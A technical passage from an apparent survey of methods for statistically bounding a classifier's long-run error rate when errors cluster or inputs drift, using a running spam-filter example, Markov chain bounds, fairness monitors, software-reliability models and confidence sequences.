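Suppose the analyst wants the failure rate to within 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. With two states and $p_{\min}=0.001$, the error $\xi$ can be at most $2.5\times10^{-7}$. The required number of visits to each regime, using the other half of the error probability, is

$$k=\frac{\ln(2|C|^2)+\ln(1/0.025)}{2\xi^2}\approx 4.6\times10^{13}.$$

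At a million messages per second, collecting that many would take 16 years. Even then, an interval of 0.1 percentage points on either side of 0.909% would extend to 1.009%, so the analyst still couldn't confirm the 1% promise.

Most of this number comes from dividing $\xi$ by $p_{\min}$. If it were enough to know the switching probabilities to within 0.001, 2.9 million visits would do. The bound demands an accuracy 4,000 times greater, which multiplies the sample size by 16 million. (Daca and colleagues add that $\zeta$ is roughly $2|C|\xi$ when $\xi$ is small, but this leaves out the division by $p_{\min}$. A reader who used it here would get a sample size a million times too small.)

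Some chains really are that sensitive. If both regimes switched with probability 0.001, each would take up half of the time, and an error of 0.0001 in one switching probability would shift that share by 2.4 percentage points. In the running example, the same error in the probability of entering the hard regime moves the failure rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The bound ignores this difference because it has to hold for every two-state chain with the same $p_{\min}$. An analyst who uses more of what is known about this particular chain needs far less data for the same precision and confidence:

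| Calculation | Hard-regime messages needed |
|---|---|
| The bound of Daca and colleagues | $4.6\times10^{13}$ |
| The same bound, after rescaling the failure rates so that 0.5% counts as 0 and 5% as 1 | $9.5\times10^{10}$ |
| Hoeffding intervals for the switching probabilities, with the failure rate calculated from their end points | about 48 million |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals, with the failure rate calculated from their end points | about 45,000 |

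The last row corresponds to about 500,000 messages in total if the number of switches is close to its expected value. The first figure is therefore a poor guide to how much data the filter needs, although the guarantee behind it is valid.

### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments by Daca and colleagues estimated reachability, the probability that a run ever reaches a given set of states, and the method did well on them. On one grid model with closed classes of up to 250,000 states, it took 5.8 seconds, while PRISM's numerical method ran out of memory. The algorithm rarely had to explore such a class, because most runs reached the goal first and stopped there.

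They also tested an older method that ends each run with a small fixed probability at every step. With a stopping probability of 0.001, it gave a wrong answer on a chain of only 41 states, because runs had to be very long to reach the goal.

For long-run averages, they reported results on 12 models, with a time limit of 15 minutes. The sampling method finished on seven. PRISM's numerical method also finished on seven, but only two were the same. In six of the seven models that sampling could handle, every closed class consists of a single state. The long-run average of a run is then the reward of the state where it ends up, so these problems differ little from reachability. The seventh has closed classes of five states. Sampling ran out of time or memory on models with large closed classes.

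The experiments also targeted a low precision. Their 95% confidence interval had a width of 0.22 for an average between 0 and 1, which is far too wide for deciding whether a failure rate is below 1%. They are good evidence that the detection of closed classes works, but weak evidence that this method can check a small error rate.

### Decision processes and better use of the data

In a decision process, the analyst needs the highest long-run failure rate that any spammer strategy can cause. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) gave the first algorithm that estimates this maximum by sampling, with a stated precision and confidence ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The algorithm also assumes a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

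Agarwal and colleagues reject the bound in the form used above because it needs "astronomic" sample sizes even for Markov chains with a handful of states. It requires the same precision for every transition, including those that hardly affect the result, and makes no use of estimates that turn out better than required. Their algorithm keeps a separate confidence interval for each transition and repeatedly uses these intervals to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the long-run average. Where a state might have successors that no run has reached, the algorithm gives them the worst possible value when calculating the lower bound and the best when calculating the upper bound. The user can stop at any time and still get valid bounds.

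They tested it on 15 discrete-time models, aiming for a precision of 0.01 at 90% confidence. Only three models, none with more than eight states, reached this within 30 minutes. Six others ended with bounds less than about 0.1 apart. On an 809-state model of a computer virus, the true value was 0 but the upper bound was still 0.53. A variant that assumes every possible successor has already appeared finished on all 15 models, the slowest in just over ten minutes. That assumption lowers confidence in the result, though only slightly if each action has been tried many times.

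A human opponent poses a further difficulty because the algorithm chooses the actions itself, which is possible only in a simulation. Ashok and colleagues, whose method also covers two-player games, note that an opponent who controls the actions could avoid the best strategy during the test. A spammer could do the same by saving the most effective tactic until the filter has passed the test.

### Sampling the stationary distribution directly

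Perfect simulation avoids the question of when to stop by drawing states directly from the stationary distribution, with no error from the choice of starting state. Propp and Wilson introduced the technique, called coupling from the past, in 1996. The program simulates the chain from every possible state at some time in the past, using the same random numbers for every run. If all the runs have merged by the present, the starting state no longer matters, and the present state is an exact sample. If not, the program starts from further back and reuses the random numbers it has already drawn.

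In the running example, draw a number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each message:

- If $U$ is below 0.001, the next message is in the hard regime, whatever the present one is.
- If $U$ is at least 0.99, the next message is in the ordinary regime, whatever the present one is.
- Otherwise the regime stays the same.

These rules reproduce the correct switching probabilities. A draw in either of the first two ranges merges the runs, which happens with probability 0.011, or once in 91 messages on average. The present regime is the one that the latest merging draw selected. It is the hard regime with probability 0.001/0.011 = 1/11, exactly that regime's long-run share. If the program then simulates one decision in the sampled regime, that decision fails with probability 0.909%. Repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers produces independent decisions, so the calculations for independent runs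 apply, including Wald's test.

In a large model, starting a run from every state would take too long. If the states have an order that every random event preserves, the program only needs to follow the runs that start from the highest and lowest states, because all other runs stay between them. *Steady-state property verification*, by El Rabih, Gorgo and colleagues, applies this to networks of queues and checks whether the last of four queues is full less than 0.1% of the time in the long run. With about 10 million states, PRISM took 8,716 seconds and perfect simulation took about 10 at the coarsest precision tested. PRISM ran out of memory at 100 million states, while perfect simulation handled $10^{16}$ in under four minutes. PRISM was faster on very small models, and halving the permitted error roughly quadrupled the time perfect simulation took.

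The method requires a chain in which every state can reach every other, and a model that a program can start in any state with any random numbers. It doesn't work on live traffic, because nobody can replay last month's messages from a different starting regime. It therefore removes the stopping problem for a large simulated system but doesn't provide the missing knowledge about a deployed one.

### Which tools offer this

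Few programs check long-run properties by sampling. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compares six tools for long-run averages, none of which is a statistical model checker. Elsewhere, the survey describes FIG, a simulator for continuous-time systems, as a statistical model checker for steady-state properties.

An older program, MRMC, supports the steady-state operator S by simulation. Katoen and Zapreev, in *Simulation-Based CTMC Model Checking*, explain that it estimates the probability of reaching each closed class and then simulates the behaviour inside that class. MRMC needs the complete chain in advance, so it knows the closed classes but can run out of memory, as numerical methods can. Katoen and Zapreev also had to set a minimum sample size of 1,000 because smaller samples sometimes made the intervals narrow too early,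 and the results were less reliable than intended.

PRISM's simulator does not support S, although Daca and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both built their programs as extensions of PRISM. MODES doesn't support it either, according to *Simulation of steady-state properties*, an entry in its developers' issue tracker that lists the operator as a feature to be added. Models as small as the running example don't need simulation, because the exact calculation is immediate.

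### Can anyone know the smallest probability?

Ashok and colleagues call a lower bound on the transition probabilities a "relatively light assumption" in many realistic settings. Their examples are chemical reactions, where scientists typically know limits on the reaction rates, and models in PRISM's language, where the probabilities appear in the model's text. In both cases, someone has measured or written down the mechanism that produces the randomness. But a message filter's regimes depend on what senders decide to do, and we have no comparable source for the probability that they will try something new.

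A wrong guess can invalidate the result. If the analyst in the running example assumed a smallest probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the ordinary regime would need only 436 visits to pass as a closed class. The first ordinary stretch lasts that long in about 65% of runs. The detection step would then usually miss the hard regime, and the analyst would report a failure rate of 0.5% at a confidence level that the method no longer guarantees.

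Even a much smaller bound gives no protection against a transition that is rarer still. Suppose a third regime begins after an ordinary message with probability one in a million, lasts 10,000 messages on average and makes the filter fail half of the time. The long-run failure rate is then 1.35%, which breaks the promise. There is a 94% chance that this regime never appears during the 63,000 messages needed to detect the closed class with $p_{\min}=0.001$, and in that case nothing in the record would distinguish this filter from the original one.

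Data can limit how likely such a regime is. If the probability of entering any new regime is the same for every message, then observing 3 million ordinary messages without one puts that probability below one in a million per message, with 95% confidence. But this is an upper bound, and the algorithm needs a lower bound on every nonzero probability. An upper bound isn't enough because a regime that never ends determines the long-run error rate once it begins, even if entering it is very improbable.

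An analyst can replace the lower bound with a limit on how long a new regime can last. For example, the operator might commit to detecting and ending any new regime within 1,000 messages on average, by retraining the filter or sending messages to human reviewers. If new regimes begin at most once in a million ordinary messages, the running example's long-run failure rate stays just below 1%, even if every decision in those regimes is wrong. At an average of 2,000 messages, the rate can reach about 1.09%.

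## Checking one stream whose errors are dependent

A customer with a deployed filter has a single stream of decisions. The customer can't restart it a thousand times from the same point, and a random sample of decisions from its log only provides information about that log. If the regime probabilities stay fixed, however, a long stream can replace repeated runs because it passes through each regime many times. For now, we assume that these probabilities are fixed and that the true label for every decision is available.

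### When one run is enough

By the ergodic theorem, if every state of a finite Markov chain can reach every other, the share of failures in a single run converges with probability 1 to the rate given by the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state. A customer in the running example who counts failures for long enough will therefore see a rate close to 0.909%.

If there is more than one closed class, each run's error rate converges to that of the class it enters, as with the vendor's good and bad installations. A customer can still check a promise about their own stream, provided the stream has already entered its closed class. But a vendor can't infer from one customer's stream what error rates other customers will get.

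The theorem doesn't say how long is long enough. That depends on how strongly the failures cluster.

### What clustering costs

Suppose that each decision fails with probability $\mu$ and that $\rho_k$ is the correlation between two decisions $k$ places apart. For large $n$, the variance of the share of failures among $n$ decisions is approximately

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\Bigl(1+2\sum_{k\geq1}\rho_k\Bigr).$$

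If the decisions are independent, every $\rho_k$ is zero and the bracket equals 1. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) calls $\mu(1-\mu)$ times the bracket the "long-run variance", which replaces the ordinary variance when errors depend on one another.

In the running example, only the regime connects one decision with another. The failure probability is 0.5% for 10/11 of the time and 5% for 1/11, so its variance is $\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot0.045^2=0.000167$. The influence of the present regime shrinks by a factor of 0.989 with each message, so the covariance of two decisions $k$ places apart is $0.000167\times0.989^k$. Dividing by $\mu(1-\mu)=0.00901$ gives

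$$\rho_k = 0.0186\times0.989^k.$$

Neighbouring decisions therefore have a correlation of only 0.018, but the correlation takes about 63 messages to halve, so there are many small terms to add. They sum to 0.0186 × 0.989/0.011 = 1.67, and the bracket equals 1 + 2 × 1.67, or about 4.3.

Ten thousand decisions then give as much information about the long-run rate as 2,300 independent ones. By the normal approximation, a 95% interval that assumes independence extends 0.19 percentage points either side of the estimate, when it should extend 0.39. The narrower interval would contain the true rate only about 65% of the time. Distinguishing a rate of 0.909% from the promised 1% requires a half-width of 0.09 points. That takes about 42,000 decisions if they are independent and 182,000 in the running example.

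### Batch means and thinning

An analyst who doesn't know the correlations can estimate their effect from the stream. The method of batch means divides the stream into blocks of equal length, calculates the share of failures in each, and treats these shares as independent measurements. The variation between blocks includes the effect of clustering only if the blocks are much longer than the clusters. For the running example, the table compares the variance of a block's failure count with what it would be if the decisions were independent.

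| Block length | Variance relative to independence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 |

Ten blocks of 1,000 give an interval of roughly 0.43 points either side, a little wider than 0.39 because ten blocks give only a rough estimate of the variance. The stated confidence is also approximate, because the failure counts of blocks this size are still skewed.

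Heinrichs uses a variant that compares each block with the next one, so that a gradual change in the model's quality mostly cancels out. The proof that this variant is valid is asymptotic and requires the influence of any past disturbance to die out exponentially, as it does in the running example. The block length must grow in proportion to the cube root of the sample size. For 10,000 decisions the cube root is about 22, and with blocks of that length the method would on average estimate the running example's long-run variance at 1.04 times the value for independent errors, missing almost all of the clustering. The theory does not specify the constant of proportionality, so the analyst still needs some idea of how long the clusters last.

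Thinning means keeping only every $k$-th decision. If the analyst keeps every hundredth of 10,000 decisions, the remaining 100 are nearly independent and carry as much information as about 98 independent ones. The full stream carries as much as 2,300 independent decisions, so thinning wastes information when the labels already exist.

Thinning is a good way to choose which decisions to label. In the running example, 1,000 labels on consecutive decisions are worth about 250 independent ones. If the 1,000 labels are collected by labeling every tenth decision, they are worth about 760, and if by labeling every thousandth, almost 1,000. Thinning, too, depends on knowing how quickly the correlations fade, and it never removes them entirely.

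### A Hoeffding bound for Markov chains

Batch means give no guarantee for a finite sample. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, proved one. Let $\hat p$ be the share of failures among $n$ decisions and $p$ the long-run rate. If the chain starts in its stationary distribution, then

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p-p|\geq\varepsilon\bigr)\ \leq\ 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,2n\varepsilon^2\Bigr).$$

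The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the present state's influence can remain after one step. In the running example it equals the second-largest eigenvalue, 0.989. The formula reduces to Okamoto's bound for independent runs when $\lambda=0$. For larger $\lambda$, the required sample is $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ times as large.

*A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) makes it easier to see where this factor comes from by comparing the chain with the laziest chain that has the same $\lambda$. At each step, the lazy chain keeps its state with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a new one from the stationary distribution. If the state alone determines whether a decision fails, decisions $k$ places apart have correlation $\lambda^k$, and $1+2\sum\lambda^k$ equals $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. No smaller factor would be valid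 for every chain.

For the running example, the factor is 181, compared with 4.3 from the variance calculation. A half-width of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence therefore requires about 330 million decisions. The factor is this large because the bound must also hold for chains in which the regime completely determines the outcome, while the regime in this example only moves the failure probability between 0.5% and 5%.

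An analyst who knows that much can split each deviation in two. Let $r_i$ be the failure probability in the regime of message $i$. Then $F_i-p=(F_i-r_i)+(r_i-p)$. Once we fix the regimes, the terms $F_i-r_i$ are independent, and Okamoto's argument covers them. The terms $r_i-p$ depend on one another, but they vary over a range of only 0.045, so their factor is $181\times0.045^2=0.37$. Together the two parts need 1.37 times the independent sample size, or about 2.5 million decisions. (This doesn't contradict the 4.3, because Okamoto's bound already allows for the much larger variance of a 50% failure rate.)

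The running example starts in the ordinary regime rather than the stationary distribution. Fan and colleagues account for this by multiplying the right-hand side by the largest ratio between a state's starting probability and its stationary probability. Here that ratio is 1/(10/11) = 1.1, which adds less than 3% to the sample size. The value of $\lambda$ affects the sample size far more. As Kachaiev points out, an upper bound on $\lambda$ is enough, but an analyst who only knew that $\lambda$ is at most 0.999 would need eleven times as many decisions.

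### What one run reveals about mixing

The mixing time is another measure of how quickly the effect of a chain's starting state fades. It is the number of steps after which the distribution of the state is within a fixed distance of the stationary distribution, wherever the chain started. With the usual distance of 1/4, the running example's mixing time is 117 messages.

If the states are visible, this number can be estimated from a single run. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2015) gave the first procedure for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run without knowing any of the chain's parameters. It applies to reversible chains, in which each transition occurs as often as its opposite in the long run. Every two-state chain that can move both ways is reversible. The 2015 procedure needed a run of order $1/(\pi_{\min}(1-\lambda)^3)$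 to estimate $1-\lambda$ to within a constant factor, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest long-run share of any state. A later version under the same title (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) reduced this to $1/(\pi_{\min}(1-\lambda))$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this shortens the run in the running example from 8 million messages to 1,000.

The procedure requires a finite set of states that can all reach one another, and the analyst must be able to see which state the chain is in. A log that records only failures isn't enough, because it doesn't show the regimes. The run also provides no information about a regime that has never occurred, so the problem of rare regimes from the previous section remains.

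### Monitors for chains with unknown probabilities

A monitor in this literature is a small program that reads a stream and updates an interval after each observation. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that check whether automated decisions are fair, such as whether a bank approves loans equally often for two groups. Their specification language also covers error rates. Its basic unit is an atomic function, which assigns a number to each fixed-length window of consecutive observations. The function's value on a run is the limit of its running average, and formulas combine these values by addition, multiplication and division.

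For the filter, let the atomic function be 1 when the current decision fails and 0 when it doesn't. Its value is the long-run failure rate. The share of harmful messages that the filter misses is the value for "harmful and passed" divided by the value for "harmful". A function of 100 consecutive observations can express "100 correct decisions in a row".

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* presents one monitor for chains whose states are all visible and another for chains whose states are partly hidden. Neither requires known transition probabilities.

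When the states are visible, the monitor records which state follows each visit to a given state. After each message in the ordinary regime, for example, the next message is either hard or ordinary. Because of the Markov property, these outcomes are independent, however long the regimes last. The monitor can therefore treat them as tosses of one coin and use the standard Hoeffding inequality, which doesn't involve a mixing time. For a product of two transition probabilities from the same state, it uses outcomes from different visits, since each visit has only one successor.

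An analyst who knows both regimes' failure rates can then use the two switching probabilities to calculate an interval for the long-run rate in the running example. A half-width of 0.1 points would still require tens of millions of messages, because the bound from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't get tighter when switches are rare.

The monitor for hidden states is closer to the customer's situation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023) introduced it in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* and explained the obstacle that the visible observations need not form a Markov chain even when the hidden states do. In the running example, the next decision fails with probability 2.7% after a correct decision followed by a failure, and 4.5% after two failures in a row. The coin-toss argument no longer works because the latest outcome alone is not enough to predict the next one.

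They assume instead that the chain has been running long enough to be in its stationary distribution, that it doesn't cycle with a fixed period, and that somebody knows an upper bound $\tau$ on its mixing time. The monitor stores the number of decisions $t$ and the share of failures so far. When a decision arrives, it updates the share and recalculates the half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{9\,\tau\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

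This half-width is valid with probability $1-\delta$ at any one time chosen in advance. To make the interval valid at all times simultaneously (a confidence sequence), the monitor replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(\pi^2t^2/(3\delta))$, which makes the 95% interval about three times as wide after a million decisions. For visible states, Henzinger and colleagues use a tighter martingale bound.

Even with the exact mixing time of 117, the intervals are very wide. If the interval is computed at one time chosen in advance, its half-width in the running example is 44 percentage points after 10,000 decisions and 4.4 points after a million. Functions of several observations need more data, because the half-width also grows in proportion to the number of observations the function depends on. Estimating the probability of "one hundred correct decisions in a row" to the same half-width as the plain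 failure rate would take about 10,000 times as much data.

The lending experiment in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* shows how many observations a monitor can need when the bound on the mixing time is loose. The simulated bank had 171 hidden states, and the monitors used a deliberately cautious bound of about 170,590 steps. One property compared how often an applicant from each group appeared and received a loan. Narrowing the half-width of its interval from 1 to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations. The other property compared approval rates within each group and would take about a trillion, because calculating those rates requires division. After some 700 million steps the estimates had almost converged, but the intervals still covered every possible value, from −1 to 1. Estimating the filter's miss rate among harmful messages would also take many more observations, because it too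 requires dividing by a small share.

The two lending monitors were fast enough, taking 47 and 18 microseconds per observation on average. In a second experiment, a random walk on the corners of a cube, Henzinger and colleagues found that the intervals improved as the known bound on the mixing time became tighter.

For the running example, the following sample sizes give a half-width of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence.

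| Method | Decisions needed | What the analyst has to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto's bound | 1.8 million | Independence, which is false here |
| Batch means | about 150,000 | Blocks much longer than the clusters; confidence only approximate |
| Hoeffding bound for Markov chains | 330 million | An upper bound on $\lambda$ |
| The same bound, applied to the regimes only | 2.5 million | Also that failures are independent within a regime and that failure probabilities differ by at most 4.5 points |
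| Monitor for hidden states | 1.9 billion | An upper bound on the mixing time |

The figures in the last three rows are for an analyst who knows $\lambda$ or the mixing time exactly. In practice, most analysts will probably have to use batch means and accept an approximate confidence level.

### Correlated tests in software reliability

Engineers who test safety-critical software have the same problem with much rarer failures. A nuclear plant's protection system may be allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, and the usual evidence that it meets this limit is a long series of tests without a failure. In two related papers, Salako and Zhao asked how strong that evidence is if the test results might be correlated.

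Both papers use a model by Klotz with two parameters, the probability $x$ that a test fails and the probability $c$ that a test fails given that the previous one failed. The correlation between neighbouring tests is $(c-x)/(1-x)$, and the tests are independent when $c=x$. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated, and doesn't have to choose one value for $c$. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, finds the prior distribution compatible with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the software.

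Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that a growing series of successful tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence that the software's failure probability is within a given bound. If the tests are independent, software with any fixed positive failure probability becomes less likely to pass them all as their number grows. But if the tests are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail. This could happen, for instance, because the tests are all easy or the procedure for recognising failures is faulty. If the bound is 1 in 10,000, software with a failure probability just above it then passes any number of tests with a probability of nearly 0.9999. After enough successes, this becomes the best remaining explanation, and confidence in the bound falls towards zero.

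*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to tests with failures and to software that might contain no faults. The possibility of perfect software prevents the collapse, but confidence is still limited. An assessor who starts out 70% sure that the software is perfect and assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation can never exceed about 93% confidence.

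Their results on when independence is a harmless assumption are mixed:

- A belief in negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes, makes almost no difference to failure-free evidence.
- A small doubt about positive correlation matters little early in testing. It also matters less if the software might be perfect.
- After 100,000 failure-free tests of software that can't be perfect, the same kind of doubt can be decisive. In one example, the 99% upper limit on the failure probability was 0.000047 under independence. Giving positive correlation a probability of 0.35% raised it to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.
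- A few failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation. If the assessor's initial belief in correlation was weak enough, a long series of successes afterwards can bring confidence close to certainty. Consecutive failures make the required series longer.

The collapse of confidence is mainly a danger for tests without failures, such as the 299 error-free decisions in the earlier test. An ordinary log of the running example contains about 91 failures in 10,000 decisions, so nobody would suspect perfect correlation. For such a log, the Klotz model instead understates the effect of dependence. Fitted to the running example, it reproduces the correlation of 0.018 between neighbours but assumes that the correlation at distance $k$ is $0.018^k$. It would therefore put the variance at 1.04 times the independent value instead of 4.3 times. Salako and Zhao say their model can't represent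 dependence over longer distances or dependence that changes over time.

More recent work on classifiers has not solved this problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to false positives and false negatives separately, but still treats the inputs as independent and identically distributed. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each situation a vehicle meets, instead of one global rate. This can account for clustered errors if the situations cause the clustering and the analyst has identified those situations.

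### Finding dependence in a log

Counting adjacent failures is quick but has little power in a short log. In 10,000 decisions, the running example produces about 2.5 adjacent pairs on average, compared with 0.8 if failures were independent, and chance could easily hide that difference. Estimating the correlation between neighbouring outcomes is no better, because the true correlation is 0.018 and the standard error at this sample size is 0.01.

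Comparing blocks works better for clusters that fade slowly. In the running example, a block of 1,000 decisions contains about nine failures on average. The standard deviation of this count would be about three if failures were independent, but is about six with the two regimes. The variance is therefore about four times its value under independence, a difference that would be easy to detect with 100 blocks. The analyst should repeat the comparison with increasingly long blocks, as in the table for batch means, until the ratio of the two variances stops rising. If it is still rising when only a few blocks remain, the log is too short to give a reliable interval.

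A large ratio can occur because errors cluster while the failure rate stays stable, or because the rate gradually rises, since both make the blocks differ. Plotting the blocks in time order can help distinguish the two, because a trend looks different from repeated bursts. But if a hard regime begins halfway through the log and lasts until its end, no calculation on that log alone can distinguish it from a permanent change.

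### When the regime probabilities change

All the intervals for the long-run rate assume that the transition probabilities that produced the log will stay the same. Suppose 182,000 decisions have given an interval just below 1%, and spammers then begin to find new wording twice as often. The probability of entering the hard regime rises from 0.001 to 0.002, and the long-run failure rate rises from 0.909% to 1.25%. The log of those 182,000 decisions was recorded before the change, so neither it nor any chain fitted to it can show the change. If the analyst keeps averaging over the whole stream, the expected share of failures doesn't pass 1% until about 66,000 decisions after the change.

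Fan and colleagues allow transition probabilities that vary from step to step, but they measure deviations from averages under a single stationary distribution. Doubling the probability of entering the hard regime changes that distribution.

The analyst could add the spammers' behaviour to the model as another state, with its own probability of starting, but the log would have to contain enough of these changes to estimate that probability. If changes start at a constant rate and the log contains exactly one, a 95% interval for the expected number in a period of the same length runs from 0.025 to 5.6. If the log contains none, the data only provide an upper limit on that number.

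*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) makes the same distinction for monitors that revise their own specifications. Its statistical bound covers the average success probability of the completed samples, and any claim about later operation needs a separate stability assumption.

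## Bounding the error rate so far while inputs drift

If senders keep changing their behaviour, the filter has no fixed failure probability to estimate, and its share of failures may never converge. But each past decision had some probability of failing when it was made, and an analyst who has the true labels can bound the average of these probabilities, however the inputs drift.

### Current risk and running risk

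As before, $F_i$ is 1 if decision $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The current risk just before that decision is

$$q_i = P(F_i=1\mid\text{everything observed before decision } i),$$

and the running risk after $n$ decisions is the average $\bar q_n=(q_1+\cdots+q_n)/n$.

The current risk depends on what the analyst can observe. In the running example, an analyst who sees the regimes always puts it at about 0.5% or 5%, while one who sees only the outcomes puts it at 0.58% after a long series of correct decisions. Both are right given their information. The bounds below hold for either analyst because they require only that the observations include all past outcomes.

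Podkopaev and Ramdas define the running risk as the average of the plain probabilities $P(F_i=1)$, which ignore earlier outcomes. This equals the average of the current risks when decisions are independent, but otherwise the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example where one roll of a die determines every decision, each decision has a plain failure probability of 1/6. After the first outcome, the current risk is 0 or 1, so the average of the current risks tends to 0 or 1, as does the share of failures. The 1/6 therefore cannot be estimated from one stream. Without independence, only the average of the current risks can be bounded from a single stream.

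### Why the bound doesn't need independence

Let $D_i=F_i-q_i$ be the difference between the outcome and the current risk. Given the past, $F_i$ has expected value $q_i$, so

$$E[D_i\mid\text{past}]=q_i-q_i=0.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence. The derivation of Okamoto's bound used independence to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Here we can take the decisions one at a time, starting with the last:

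$$E\bigl[e^{s(D_1+\cdots+D_n)}\bigr]=E\Bigl[e^{s(D_1+\cdots+D_{n-1})}\,E\bigl[e^{sD_n}\mid\text{past}\bigr]\Bigr]\leq e^{s^2/8}\,E\bigl[e^{s(D_1+\cdots+D_{n-1})}\bigr].$$

The past determines the first factor, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the second. Repeating the step $n$ times gives $e^{ns^2/8}$, exactly as for independent decisions. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so

$$P\bigl(|\bar F_n-\bar q_n|\geq\varepsilon\bigr)\leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

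where $\bar F_n$ is the share of failures so far. The proof never uses a common failure probability, a Markov chain or a mixing time.

Clustered failures make the interval for the long-run rate much wider, but not the interval for the running risk. By the normal approximation, 10,000 decisions in the running example determine the long-run rate to within 0.39 percentage points and the running risk to within 0.18. A stream with unusually many hard messages has a high share of failures, but its running risk is also high, so the difference between them stays small. However, the result for the running risk describes only the decisions already made.

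### Confidence sequences

The bound above holds at one sample size chosen in advance, but the operator of a filter will want to check the results continually. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a 95% confidence sequence as a series of intervals that all contain their targets simultaneously with probability at least 95%. The target can change with every decision, as the running risk does.

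They also give a formula that needs no tuning. Let $V_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\bar F_{i-1})^2$ measure the variation in the outcomes, and let $v$ be $V_n$ or 1, whichever is larger. When failures are rare, $V_n$ is close to the number of failures. The 95% confidence sequence for the running risk is

$$\bar F_n\ \pm\ \frac{1.7\sqrt{v\,(\ln\ln(2v)+3.8)}+3.4\ln\ln(2v)+13}{n}.$$

Howard and colleagues derive it by dividing the stream into periods, each ending when $v$ has doubled. For each period they draw a straight line, chosen so that the accumulated difference between failures and current risks has only a small chance of ever crossing it. These chances shrink from period to period and, for the upper and lower limits together, add up to at most 5%.

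| Decisions | Failures | 95% confidence sequence | Ordinary 95% interval, for one look at independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.04% to 0.96% | 0.36% to 0.64% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.39% to 0.61% | 0.46% to 0.54% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.47% to 0.53% | 0.49% to 0.51% |

Allowing for unlimited looks and arbitrary drift therefore makes the interval two to three times as wide. At the running example's average error rate of 0.909%, the upper limit would fall below 1% after about 230,000 decisions.

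*Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives a newer formula that also allows the risk to drift. Chugg and Ramdas tested it on a stream whose mean fell from 0.8 to 0.2 after about 1,000 observations. Their intervals and those of Howard and colleagues followed the running average, but a popular formula that assumes a fixed mean did not. The new intervals were usually narrower than those of Howard and colleagues at sample sizes up to about a million, but they are wider when failures are very rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the new formula counts each failure as 4.3 units of variation instead of about 1, and after 100,000 decisions its half-width is 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.11. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives an approximate alternative that becomes exact only as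 the sample grows and also covers dependent observations with changing means.

### Testing for a harmful rise in the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to decide when to raise an alarm. From labelled examples collected before deployment, they calculate an upper limit on the original error rate and add a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. They raise an alarm when the lower limit on the running risk exceeds this total. If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. For the filter, one can compare the lower limit on the running risk with the fixed limit of 1% instead.

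Their analysis of drifting data assumes independent observations whose distribution may change at every step. They don't need independence, because the bound they take from Howard and colleagues also covers dependent decisions. Without independence, the alarm applies to the average of the current risks.

In one simulation of drift, a classifier separates two overlapping classes. The share of the class it recognises less well starts at 25% and rises by 10 percentage points after every 200 examples until it reaches 85%. This raises the classifier's error rate from about 13% to 29%. The test consistently detects the harmful shift, but the running risk reacts slowly because it averages over all examples so far. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the current risk exceeds the limit after 400 examples, and the running risk only after about 945.

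They also fed corrupted images to networks trained on clean ones. For handwritten digits, they set the tolerance at 10 points and repeated each test 50 times. Shifting the digit within the image was the only corruption that consistently raised an alarm, though it looks the least harmful to a human eye. In a second experiment, a network gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and an error meant that the set did not include the true label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm.

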